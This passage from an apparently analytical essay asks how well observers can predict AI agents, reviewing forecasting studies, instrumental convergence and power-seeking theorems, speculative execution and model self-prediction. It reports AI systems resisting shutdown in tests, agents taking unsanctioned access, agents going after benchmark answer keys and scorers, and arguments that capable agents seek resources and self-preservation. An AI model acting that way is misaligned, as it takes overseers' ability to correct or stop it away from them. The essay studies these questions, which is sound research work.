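If outcomes depend mostly on the task, an observer should be able to predict them by learning to recognise which tasks an agent can do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) tested whether agents can make such predictions. Three models attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. For each model, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, so the forecaster was as capable as the agent it was judging.

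Before a run, the forecaster could read the task and the existing code, but it could not run the code at any stage. During the run, it saw what the agent had done in the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the run, it examined the finished code and was instructed either to judge whether the code was correct or to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
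| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run, judging correctness | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, looking for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts were far too optimistic in nearly every case, though Claude became too pessimistic near the end of its runs. Among forecasts made before or after a run, those made by looking for bugs had probabilities closest to the actual frequencies. For Claude, looking for bugs reduced the average gap from 37 percentage points to 24. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a short, plausible, but incorrect change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

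A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless for judging individual runs. Someone who said "35%" about every run by GPT-5.2-Codex would be perfectly calibrated on these tasks without knowing anything about them. Rescaling that model's ordinary forecasts reduced the average gap to one point, a much better result than looking for bugs achieved, but it couldn't make the forecasts better at separating successes from failures.

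Researchers can measure that ability by checking how often a randomly chosen successful run received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 50%. Forecasts made before the run scored between 53% and 64%, and ordinary forecasts made afterwards scored between 51% and 58%. The earlier forecasts did slightly better for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

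Watching the run didn't help much either. Confidence usually fell as the agent worked, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs.

Kaddour and colleagues also report the average squared difference between forecast and result, where lower is better. The best scores before or after the run were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Forecasting each model's actual success rate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. This comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because the success rates come from the same tasks, but the forecasters did worse even though they could see the code.

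A forecaster reading the finished code no longer has to predict any of the agent's actions, so these results are strong evidence for the inverted pattern. They are also roughly the opposite of Vingean unpredictability, because a Vingean agent's surprising actions turn out better than the observer expects, and these forecasters expected too much. However, Kaddour and colleagues didn't record which actions surprised the forecasters. An experienced programmer might have made better forecasts, and anyone allowed to run the tests could have found out the result.

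*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests two possible warning signs of failure on simulated customer-service tasks: how surprising an agent's text was by its own probabilities, and how confident the agent said it was. In the same pairwise test, these signals picked out the successful run between 47% and 69% of the time. When the model Kimi-K2.5 handled retail customers, runs with less surprising text were no more likely to succeed.

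### When success becomes predictable

The outcome is easy to predict when an agent nearly always succeeds. Kimi-K2.5 completed 44.7% of the retail tasks and 96.5% of the telecoms tasks. An observer who knew these rates would have had 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the outcome of a retail run and 0.22 bits about that of a telecoms run. The warning signs were still weak in the telecoms runs, but the observer could have predicted most outcomes without them.

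The same change also appears over time. Lee puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 3 hours in August 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of roughly that length the following spring. The uncertainty about whether a model will succeed at a three-hour task therefore fell from 1 bit to about 0.72.

As agents master shorter tasks, people give them longer ones, and the range of task lengths where success is uncertain moves up too. On METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate falls from 80% on 15-minute tasks to 20% on tasks of nearly 4 hours. Beyond that range, an observer can predict failure with some confidence. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

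An agent may also master a benchmark before it masters the corresponding work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If so, the inverted pattern will last longer in real work than on benchmarks.

Reliable success alone doesn't make an agent Vingean. An agent that masters a domain by following the standard procedure without mistakes is as predictable as a bus on its usual route. An agent becomes Vingean only if it becomes reliable while its actions remain hard to predict or become harder to predict.

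To detect such a turn, researchers would need to test successive models with the same observer and the same tasks. Before each run, the observer would forecast the outcome and the main actions, at a level of detail where a different action could change the result. Suppose the observer's forecasts removed 60% of the uncertainty about an older model's actions and 5% of the uncertainty about its outcomes. If the figures for a newer model were 20% and 80%, the pattern would have reversed. Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts only of outcomes, while Bai and colleagues predicted only actions, by probing agents for their next tool call.

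An agent that picks at random among many routes that work equally well could also produce a reversal like this. To rule that out, the researchers would also have to test the third condition. They could pause the run after each surprising action, ask the observer how likely success would be if a coin toss had chosen that action, and check whether the agent succeeds more often than the observer estimated.

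## The view that shared instrumental goals make strategies foreseeable

An observer can sometimes predict part of an agent's strategy without knowing the agent's goal. Money is useful for opening a bakery and for crossing an ocean, so a stranger who plans to do either will probably try to get some. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources and continued operation. If the thesis is true, even a much less capable observer should be able to foresee some of what a capable agent will do, which appears to limit how unpredictable such an agent can be.

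### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he illustrates them with a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to break into other machines and take their resources, because it could then play more. An agent would also protect its goals. For example, an agent that loves books would guard against any modification that made it burn them, since its future self would then work against what it now values.

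Omohundro applies this argument beyond chess, to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He expects capable systems to approach that description because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro thinks a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for and remove such inconsistencies, and so come to act like the rational agent of economic theory.

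The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An intermediate goal is convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He is less sure than Omohundro that agents would remove all their inconsistencies, because inconsistencies do little harm to an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit them.

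The exceptions he notes are as useful to a forecaster as his list of shared goals. Staying in operation helps an agent only if its goal extends into the future. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as another one has the same goal. Even intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

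Bostrom presents convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. The other two are to trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended and, if it began as a copy of a human brain, to expect it to have inherited human motives. He argues that convergence becomes a better guide as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. By Vinge's Principle, however, an agent's exact actions become harder to predict as it becomes more capable.

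### The alien machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky sees no conflict between these two claims. *Instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong wiki article credited to him, gives the example of a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor has no idea what it is for but can guess that intelligent beings built it, because many projects involve moving materials and energy, and pipes and superconductors do this efficiently. The best way to transport energy is probably much the same whether one wants to make diamonds or paperclips, even though the two have almost nothing in common.

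The visitor works backwards from a finished machine, whereas a forecaster would have to predict the pipes before landing. Yudkowsky makes that kind of forecast only for broad categories. He pictures the world as an extremely complicated game in which a highly capable player must decide at the start whether to gather more resources later or never to gather any. An observer can be fairly confident that the player will choose to gather them, but can't predict how. Yudkowsky therefore calls convergence "a caveat to Vingean uncertainty", his other name for Vingean unpredictability.

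Confidence falls quickly as the predicted strategy becomes more specific. A better plan would probably still involve acquiring resources, but it could easily not involve mining them with pickaxes. An observer also can't predict that an agent will choose a plan just because the plan would work. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but nobody should expect him to buy it if another seller charges $400. To predict a strategy, an observer has to believe that the agent has no better alternative, and a more capable agent is good at finding alternatives that the observer has missed.

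Bostrom makes much the same distinction. He thinks we can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the convergent goals, but not which actions it will take, which might exploit undiscovered physics. A commentary on his thesis, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, concludes that convergence makes such systems "slightly more predictable".

One could object that "slightly" understates the effect, because some broad categories of behaviour matter much more than the details. The people responsible for an agent may not care which commands it runs but care a great deal about whether it will let them stop it. If they can predict that from convergence, they know the most important thing about its behaviour, even if every command surprises them. This objection is consistent with Vinge's Principle, which concerns exact actions. The two sides disagree about which level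 of detail to use when calling an agent unpredictable.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows where predictions from convergence fail. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns, because extra pawns usually help it win, so an observer who predicts this will mostly be right. But the program will give up a pawn whenever doing so improves its chance of checkmate. It selects these exceptions for their results, as the third condition for Vingean unpredictability requires, so they aren't random errors. The observer can therefore predict many of the program's ordinary moves and still miss the sacrifices that defeat him.

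### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of the thesis. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. For the results about shutdown, only the average reward per step over an unlimited future matters, so the agent heads for wherever that average is highest.

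Suppose an agent can spend the rest of time in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and that these are worth 0, 1 and 2 points in some order. Being switched off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and the optimal agent keeps running in the other four. If being switched off is one of 1,000 states the agent could settle in, each with a different reward, it is the best state in only one in a thousand of the possible orders.

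Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. They prove that, for any reward function and any state in which the agent could stay, at least half of the orbit favours ending up somewhere else, provided there is another state in which it could stay. An agent can pass through the kitchen and still end up elsewhere, but it can never leave the switched-off state, so it has to avoid shutdown completely to end up elsewhere. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound to three-quarters for a small example and suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

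The proof assumes a fully visible world and an optimal agent, but some information is hidden in most real tasks, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned behaviour. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

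The result depends on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they could deliberately reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. A forecaster who knows something about the actual rewards should rely on that knowledge, because what holds for most possible rewards is weak evidence about rewards that someone has chosen carefully.

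The theorem is also about where optimal agents tend to end up, not the actions that take them there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. How informative the theorem is therefore depends on the question. In the example with 1,000 states, suppose an observer first gives even odds on whether the agent will accept shutdown, and then treats every rearrangement of the rewards as equally likely. His uncertainty about whether it will accept shutdown falls from 1 bit to about 0.01 bits.

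However, he still has about 10 bits of uncertainty about which of the 1,000 states the agent will settle in. Learning that the agent has avoided shutdown would remove only about 0.001 bits. In a larger world, he could be even more confident that the agent will avoid shutdown, but this would tell him even less about where it will go.

### Why a useful option may not be the one an agent chooses

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests how much convergence helps predict an agent's behaviour in a more general setting. He draws the agent's preferences among outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome, to represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal. He then compares options by which outcomes each would let the agent bring about, and with what probabilities.

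A random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything the alternative allows and more. Survival is roughly such an option, because a surviving agent can act or remain as inactive as a destroyed one. Free information is another, because the agent can always ignore it. The agent is practically certain to choose an option that expands its possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, and will accept some risk to get it.

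Real options rarely compare so neatly. An agent choosing between more computing time and access to a customer database would gain some abilities and give up others either way. One might try to compare such options by how much choice they offer, regardless of which outcomes are involved, but Tarsney has a counterexample:

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
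| Go down, then choose the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers more choice, but an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and one that prefers B to A will go down and take the second lottery. An observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences has at best an even chance of predicting which way it will go.

Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations convergence doesn't help an observer predict what an agent will choose. He thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent repairing a program normally has no such chance, so the theory is least helpful for the work that language-model agents usually do.

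*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, also starts from randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that rational agents would be biased towards preserving their desires, keeping more choices available for later and leaving less to chance, but he finds no bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. The bias against chance is relevant to the second condition for Vingean unpredictability, that the observer predicts the outcome better than the actions. An agent that removes sources of bad luck makes its success easier to predict, even for an observer who can't foresee how it will remove them.

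These results all assume that agents choose whatever best serves their preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even then, an observer can't infer what an agent will do from what would be useful to it, because agents have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An observer who knew only that money is useful could predict that Thorstad would accept his salary, but would need to know what else he cares about, and how much, to predict that he wouldn't rob a bank.

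Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Forecasting ordinary strategies depends on a much weaker claim, but it still requires knowing how an agent weighs its goals. As evidence that language models can weigh them sensibly, he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answers in a short conversation may differ from its actions many steps into a difficult task.

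### Predicting whether, how often and when

Someone watching a language-model agent usually knows its task, because a person assigned it. This removes much of the uncertainty about goals that the convergence argument was designed to overcome. The argument can still help predict the means the agent will use. For example, an agent that needs a missing password has a reason to look for it whether the program it is repairing calculates taxes or draws maps. But the observer often doesn't know how much weight the agent will give to finishing the task when its instructions forbid the easiest route.

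It is also much easier to predict that a behaviour will occur in at least one of many runs than to predict which runs it will occur in. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance, in each run, of taking access that nobody gave it. Over 10,000 independent runs, the probability that it does so at least once is above 99.99%. But an observer who predicts for every run that it won't do so will still be right about 99.9% of the time. Neither prediction helps identify the dangerous runs.

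The AI Security Institute's incident raises a similar problem with real agents. An observer who expected agents to seek extra access could have predicted unsanctioned actions in some runs. But nearly all of them came from one model, and five of the seven models took none, although extra access would presumably have been useful to all seven. Differences in ability, training or instructions might explain the gap, but the observer couldn't have predicted it from the usefulness of access alone.

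The prediction may also be right in general but wrong about what the agent wants. Information is a standard example of a convergent goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly seeking it. But predicting that they would seek information would not have shown whether they wanted the answer keys or the workings of the scorer, which is what Cotra got wrong.

Shutdown should be a better case for the theory, because even Tarsney's cautious analysis supports survival as a convergent goal. Palisade Research, an AI-safety organisation, has tested whether models resist shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later attributed the resistance in those tests to ambiguous instructions. If they are right, a model may interfere with a shutdown without valuing its own survival, because it treats finishing the task as the more important instruction.

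This explanation is close to instrumental convergence, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can keep playing chess, not because it values survival for its own sake. A clearer instruction might make the resistance disappear by changing what the model is trying to do, which would fit Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that designers can counteract. But that definition also makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any failure to resist to some instruction or training that counteracted the drive.

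### Machines that repeat stories about machines

A model might also resist shutdown because its training text describes machines that do. Many appear in science fiction, and the training text presumably also includes discussions of Omohundro's chess robot. If the Assistant is a character learned partly from such text, as the persona account suggests, it could imitate these machines without working out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task.

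Both explanations allow an observer to predict that some models will resist, so a test that merely finds resistance can't distinguish them from each other or from confusion about instructions. A better test would change the circumstances while keeping the rest of the task the same. One would roughly expect the following effects:

| Change to the test | If the model reasons about its task | If the instructions are ambiguous | If the model imitates stories |
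|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Less resistance | Less resistance | Little change |
| Another copy will finish the task | Less resistance | Little change | Little change |
| The instructions give shutdown priority | Less resistance, if the model values obedience | Little or no resistance | Less resistance, if this suggests an obedient character |
| The scene resembles science fiction | Little change | Little change | More resistance |

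The second row is especially useful because it tests Bostrom's point that software may have no reason to preserve any one copy of itself. If a model resisted just as often when an identical copy was ready to take over, concern for the task would be a poor explanation for the resistance. This inference holds only if the model believes the copy can finish the work, which the researchers would need to check separately.

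The explanations could also be true together. A model might get the idea of avoiding shutdown from a story and then use it because it helps with the task. It could also acquire a similar habit through training without reasoning about the future. Thorstad describes a simple game-playing agent that was supposed to collect keys and open chests, but learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An observer who saw it gathering keys might reasonably have inferred from convergence that it was preparing to open many chests, and so predicted the wrong outcome.

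The cause of shutdown resistance matters when an observer forecasts the behavior of more capable agents. If the resistance comes from reasoning about the task, better agents should notice more opportunities for it and find methods the observer hasn't considered. The observer might become more confident that an agent will try to keep running but less able to predict how. If the resistance comes from stories, people who know those stories should still recognize its methods, and its frequency should depend heavily on how researchers describe the situation. A high rate in a dramatic test would then be a poor guide to how often the same model resists shutdown during ordinary work.

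## How often a weaker observer can guess the next action

Measurement can partly answer whether a less capable observer can predict an agent's actions, and engineers have measured this while trying to make agents faster. Bai and colleagues had a model guess its own tool calls. Other engineers usually have a smaller or faster model guess. In this method, called speculative execution, software starts work on each guess while the agent waits for a web page to load or for a large model to finish reasoning. The software keeps the work if the guess matches the real action and discards it otherwise.

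A wrong guess does no harm as long as the software speculates only on steps it can undo or ignore, such as searches, and not on payments or deletions. The share of guesses that match measures how often one model predicted another's next action, over thousands of steps that were not selected for being interesting. The engineers wanted speed, and guesses that take little compute can save time even when most are wrong, so an observer that tried harder to predict correctly could probably do better than these figures.

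### Chess moves, shop enquiries and searches

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on chess, among other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the moves at high reasoning effort. While it was thinking, a second GPT-5, set to low effort and prompted to predict quickly, named three moves the first might make. Over five runs of 30 steps, one of the three matched the move played 54.7% of the time.

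In a position with 20 legal moves, three random guesses would include the right one 15% of the time. If an observer divides a probability of 54.7% equally among his three guesses and the rest equally among the other 17 moves, his average surprise is about 3.7 bits. That is about 14% less than the 4.3 bits for someone who considers all 20 moves equally likely. With 35 legal moves, the reduction would be about 20%. He could do better by ranking his three guesses, but he would still be very uncertain about the next move.

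This was also a mild test, because the observer and the player were the same model and differed mainly in thinking time. The gap in ability between them is presumably much smaller than that between an amateur and Deep Blue. Ye and colleagues chose this pairing because it gave the most accurate predictions.

In a simulated online shop, the guessing model had to predict the customer's next request and then the calls the agent would make in response. It predicted 22% to 38% of the calls correctly, depending on which model or models did the guessing. Some of the misses were presumably failures to predict the customer rather than the agent.

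In the web-search test on HotpotQA, the guessing model predicted what Wikipedia would return, and the agent chose its next call from that prediction. With three guesses, up to 46% of the time one of these calls matched the call the agent made after seeing the real page. Because the agent chose the calls, it did part of the predicting itself.

Ye and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if its wording matched the agent's exactly. A search for "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" doesn't match one for "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list", although the two would probably find much the same pages. They noticed that stronger guessing models often scored lower because they worded their searches in more varied ways. An observer who understands the agent's plan well can therefore still score low.

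### Predicting the agent or predicting its surroundings

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, used a less capable observer and a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini made predictions about agents built on GPT-5.4 or, for web browsing, GPT-5-mini. With one guess per step and no memory of earlier runs, it was exactly right between 12.5% and 20.5% of the time on the six benchmarks. However, it wasn't always predicting the agent:

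| Benchmark | What the model predicted | Without memory | Best result with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | The agent's action | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (browsing with images) | The agent's action | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | What the agent would observe | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | What the agent would observe | 17.6% | 33.8% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | Both, scored on the action | 12.7% | 19.9% |
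| HotpotQA (questions) | Both, scored on the action | 20.5% | 27.5% |

An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a list of what is on a shelf. A model can predict observations correctly without being able to predict the agent's next action, so the ALFWorld and PDDL results are not evidence for or against Vingean unpredictability. On tau2-bench and HotpotQA, the model had to predict the observation before the action, so a wrong observation could lead it to the wrong action even if it would have predicted the action correctly from the real observation.

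Only the two browsing benchmarks required the observer to guess the action itself, and in both the observer couldn't see the web page the agent was using. The agent clicks a button by giving a number that software assigns to the button when the page loads. The observer might therefore expect the agent to press "Add to basket" without knowing that the button was number 12. Li and colleagues consider these numbers the main source of error in web browsing. The agent resembles the thermostat here, because the observer might well predict the click if it could see the page.

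Memory of past runs improved the predictions on every benchmark. Li and colleagues gave the guessing model statistics on which actions tend to follow which, examples of similar situations, and warnings about its own repeated mistakes. This more than doubled its accuracy on ALFWorld's repetitive chores, but raised it by only 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored on actions.

On all four of those benchmarks, the model predicted the agent's actions better in successful runs than in failed ones. This result, reported in an appendix, is the most relevant to Vinge's idea. Without memory, the difference was largest on HotpotQA, where the model correctly predicted 26.7% of actions in successful runs and 12.7% in failed ones. Given the overall rate of 20.5%, these figures imply that about 73% of the actions it predicted correctly came from successful runs, compared with about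 51% of the actions it missed.

If the agent's surprising actions were its insights, one might have expected its actions to be harder to guess in successful runs. Li and colleagues suggest that failing agents search more erratically, which would make their actions harder to guess. But the result doesn't settle whether the third condition holds, because hard questions may cause both unusual searches and failures. An unusual search could still be the best available response to a hard question. Testing the condition would require comparing different actions at the same point in the same run.

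### When the agent fails to predict itself

A match rate of 20% seems low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what a more capable observer would achieve. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, provide a useful comparison. They stopped agents just before each tool call and asked several models to predict it from the task and the run so far. The agents were two small versions of Qwen, each with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The observers were smaller models from the same families and the agents themselves, answering without their usual reasoning. A prediction had to match both the tool and all its arguments:

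| Observer | Predicting Qwen3-4B | Predicting Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model (0.6 or 0.8 billion parameters) | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| Next smallest (1.7 or 2 billion) | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| The agent itself | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| The agent after training to predict itself | 61.2% | 66.3% |

The observer's predictions improved as its ability approached the agent's, which Vinge's Principle would lead us to expect. But Qwen3-4B failed to predict 71% of its own calls, even though observer and agent had the same knowledge and skill. Most of the unpredictability at this level of detail must therefore have another source, such as the reasoning the agent hadn't yet done or the many ways to word a search. A model can predict itself well at a coarser level of detail. The probes that Bai and colleagues inserted near the start of a model's reasoning usually identified the right tool.

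The last row shows the effect of practice. Ji and colleagues trained each agent both to do its tasks and to predict its own next call. Its prediction accuracy about doubled, while its success rate on the tasks barely changed. Because the training altered the agent as well as its forecasts, part of the gain may have come from the agent becoming easier to predict. Nobody gave the smaller models the same practice on the larger models' runs, so it is unclear how much of the gap they could have closed.

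When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on searches and then tested it on airline customer service, its accuracy in predicting its own calls rose from 35.6% to 45.6%, but its success rate fell from 21.6% to 17.6%. An observer might likewise get better at predicting an agent's routine calls without learning to make the decisions the task depends on.

### From one step to a whole run

All these observers predicted one step at a time, and their errors would add up over a run. If an observer is right 55% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, he predicts ten steps in a row only 0.25% of the time (0.55^10). He would need to be right about 93% of the time at each step to have an even chance of getting all ten right. The chess result also depended on three guesses per move. A forecaster who kept that allowance over ten moves would have to list 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences,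 and the list would usually still not include the real one.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because some runs are more routine than others. Suppose an observer predicts 90% of steps in half of all runs and 20% in the other half. His average is still 55%, but he now predicts ten steps in a row correctly about 17% of the time, nearly always in the routine runs. The difference Li and colleagues found between successful and failed runs suggests that real agents vary in this way, though to a lesser degree.

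The published match rates also overstate how well an observer could forecast a whole run in advance. Li and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the guessing model made each prediction from the agent's true history, even when its earlier guesses were wrong. Someone forecasting before the run doesn't get these corrections, so once he gets an important tool result wrong, he bases the rest of his forecast on events that didn't happen.

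An observer can forecast an agent's plan correctly and still get individual steps wrong. For example, the agent may open two files in the opposite order from the one he expected, which counts as two errors, and still make the repair he predicted. Multiplying per-step accuracies applies only to exact sequences of actions, so we can't use it to work out how often an observer would get the plan right.

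### Putting the predictor in the agent's place

A match rate doesn't show whether the actions an observer failed to predict were important. If he misses half of a champion's moves but would have played equally good ones, the champion has no advantage over him. One way to check is to have the predictor act in the agent's place and compare their results. By Vinge's Principle, a perfect predictor would do as well as the agent. If an imperfect one also does as well, its wrong predictions didn't hurt its results, but if it does much worse, some of the actions it missed were probably the ones that made the agent better.

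One experiment by Ye and colleagues comes close to this substitution test. They had models tune a Linux setting that controls how long a program must run before another can interrupt it. The aim was to minimise latency, measured as the delay that 95% of operations stay within. A fast model adjusted the setting every second, while a slower model considered the results for 10 to 15 seconds at a time and then overruled the fast one.

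The fast model alone settled on a setting of 0.55 milliseconds, which gave a latency of 36.24 milliseconds. The two models together settled on 0.2 milliseconds, which gave a latency of 30.26 milliseconds. Latency was about 20% higher without the slow model, which suggests that the slow model contributed something the fast one couldn't.

But the fair comparison would be with the slow model alone rather than with the pair. On its own, the slow model took about 200 seconds to find the setting that the pair found in 10 to 15, so the fast model's experiments evidently helped it. Ye and colleagues also didn't measure how often the two models would have chosen the same setting, so we can't tell whether the fast model predicted well but missed a few important choices, or predicted poorly throughout.

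The experiment also only approximates RandomBlue, which draws its moves from the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue. It used the fast model to reduce latency, not to predict the slow model, and got no probabilities from it. The fast model was more like an amateur who takes over Kasparov's game and plays whatever looks best to him.

Researchers could build a RandomBlue for a language-model agent by asking the observer for the probability of each action the agent might take next, drawing one action according to those probabilities, carrying it out and repeating. The result could be misleading, because this imitation could fail at nearly every task even if the observer was right about the agent most of the time. If the observer gave ruinous actions a total probability of 5% at each step, for example, the imitation would avoid all of them over 40 steps only 13% of the time.

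A less drastic version would replace only one action. When the agent does something the observer thought unlikely, researchers could restart the run from that point with the action the observer thought most likely, let the agent continue, and repeat this many times. Worse results would suggest that the agent's action was better than the observer's guess, while equally good results would suggest that it had no advantage. In chess, researchers could start with a simpler test by playing GPT-5 at low effort against GPT-5 at high effort and comparing the score with the 54.7%.

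### Models that predict themselves and each other

How well a model predicts another's actions depends on more than its ability. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether it would favour the short-term option in a dilemma or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

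Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still well below Llama's accuracy on itself. Vinge's Principle allows a more capable observer to do worse than the model it observes, because the principle is that perfect prediction requires equal ability, not that greater ability is enough.

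Binder and colleagues attribute the advantage to introspection, meaning that a model has access to facts about itself that an outsider can't learn from its training examples. Other researchers dispute this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, reports that they found models generally predict similar models better, and that a model predicts itself no better than one would expect given that no other model is as similar to it. The paper accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but not that this requires any awareness of how they work.

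Under both explanations, an observer that resembles the agent is the better choice. The customer-service results from Li and colleagues fit this. With memory, the cheap GPT-5.4-nano predicted 30.3% of the actions of an agent built on GPT-5.4, while GPT-4.1-mini, from an older family, predicted 19.9%. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini predicted only 24.2%, and on HotpotQA GPT-5.4-nano did worse than GPT-4.1-mini.

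Models' advantage in predicting themselves also seems to be limited to simple behaviour. They couldn't usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user (76.5% to 74.5%). An agent's run is much longer than a film review, so there is little reason to expect a model to predict its own run just by being asked.

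Greater ability can make a model easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to infer models' beliefs from some of their responses and use those beliefs to predict other responses, including decisions in unfamiliar subjects and under new kinds of instruction. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so an observer needed less information about each one. Knowing what a consistent agent believes and wants lets an observer predict some of its choices, but it helps less when a choice depends on a calculation the observer can't do.

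### People as observers

None of the engineering studies tested people, and models may be poor stand-ins for them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answer to a variation on each question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model given the same task agreed with the volunteers only about 60% of the time.

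The volunteers' accuracy depended heavily on how the question changed. When the new question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", they were right 82% of the time, often just by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. When it reversed an assumption behind the old question, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Volunteers who could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer predicted hardly any better, at 63.4% correct, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of them focused on a plausible detail that had no bearing on the new answer. The experiment was small and used an old model that took no actions, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on an observer's feeling that he understands an agent.

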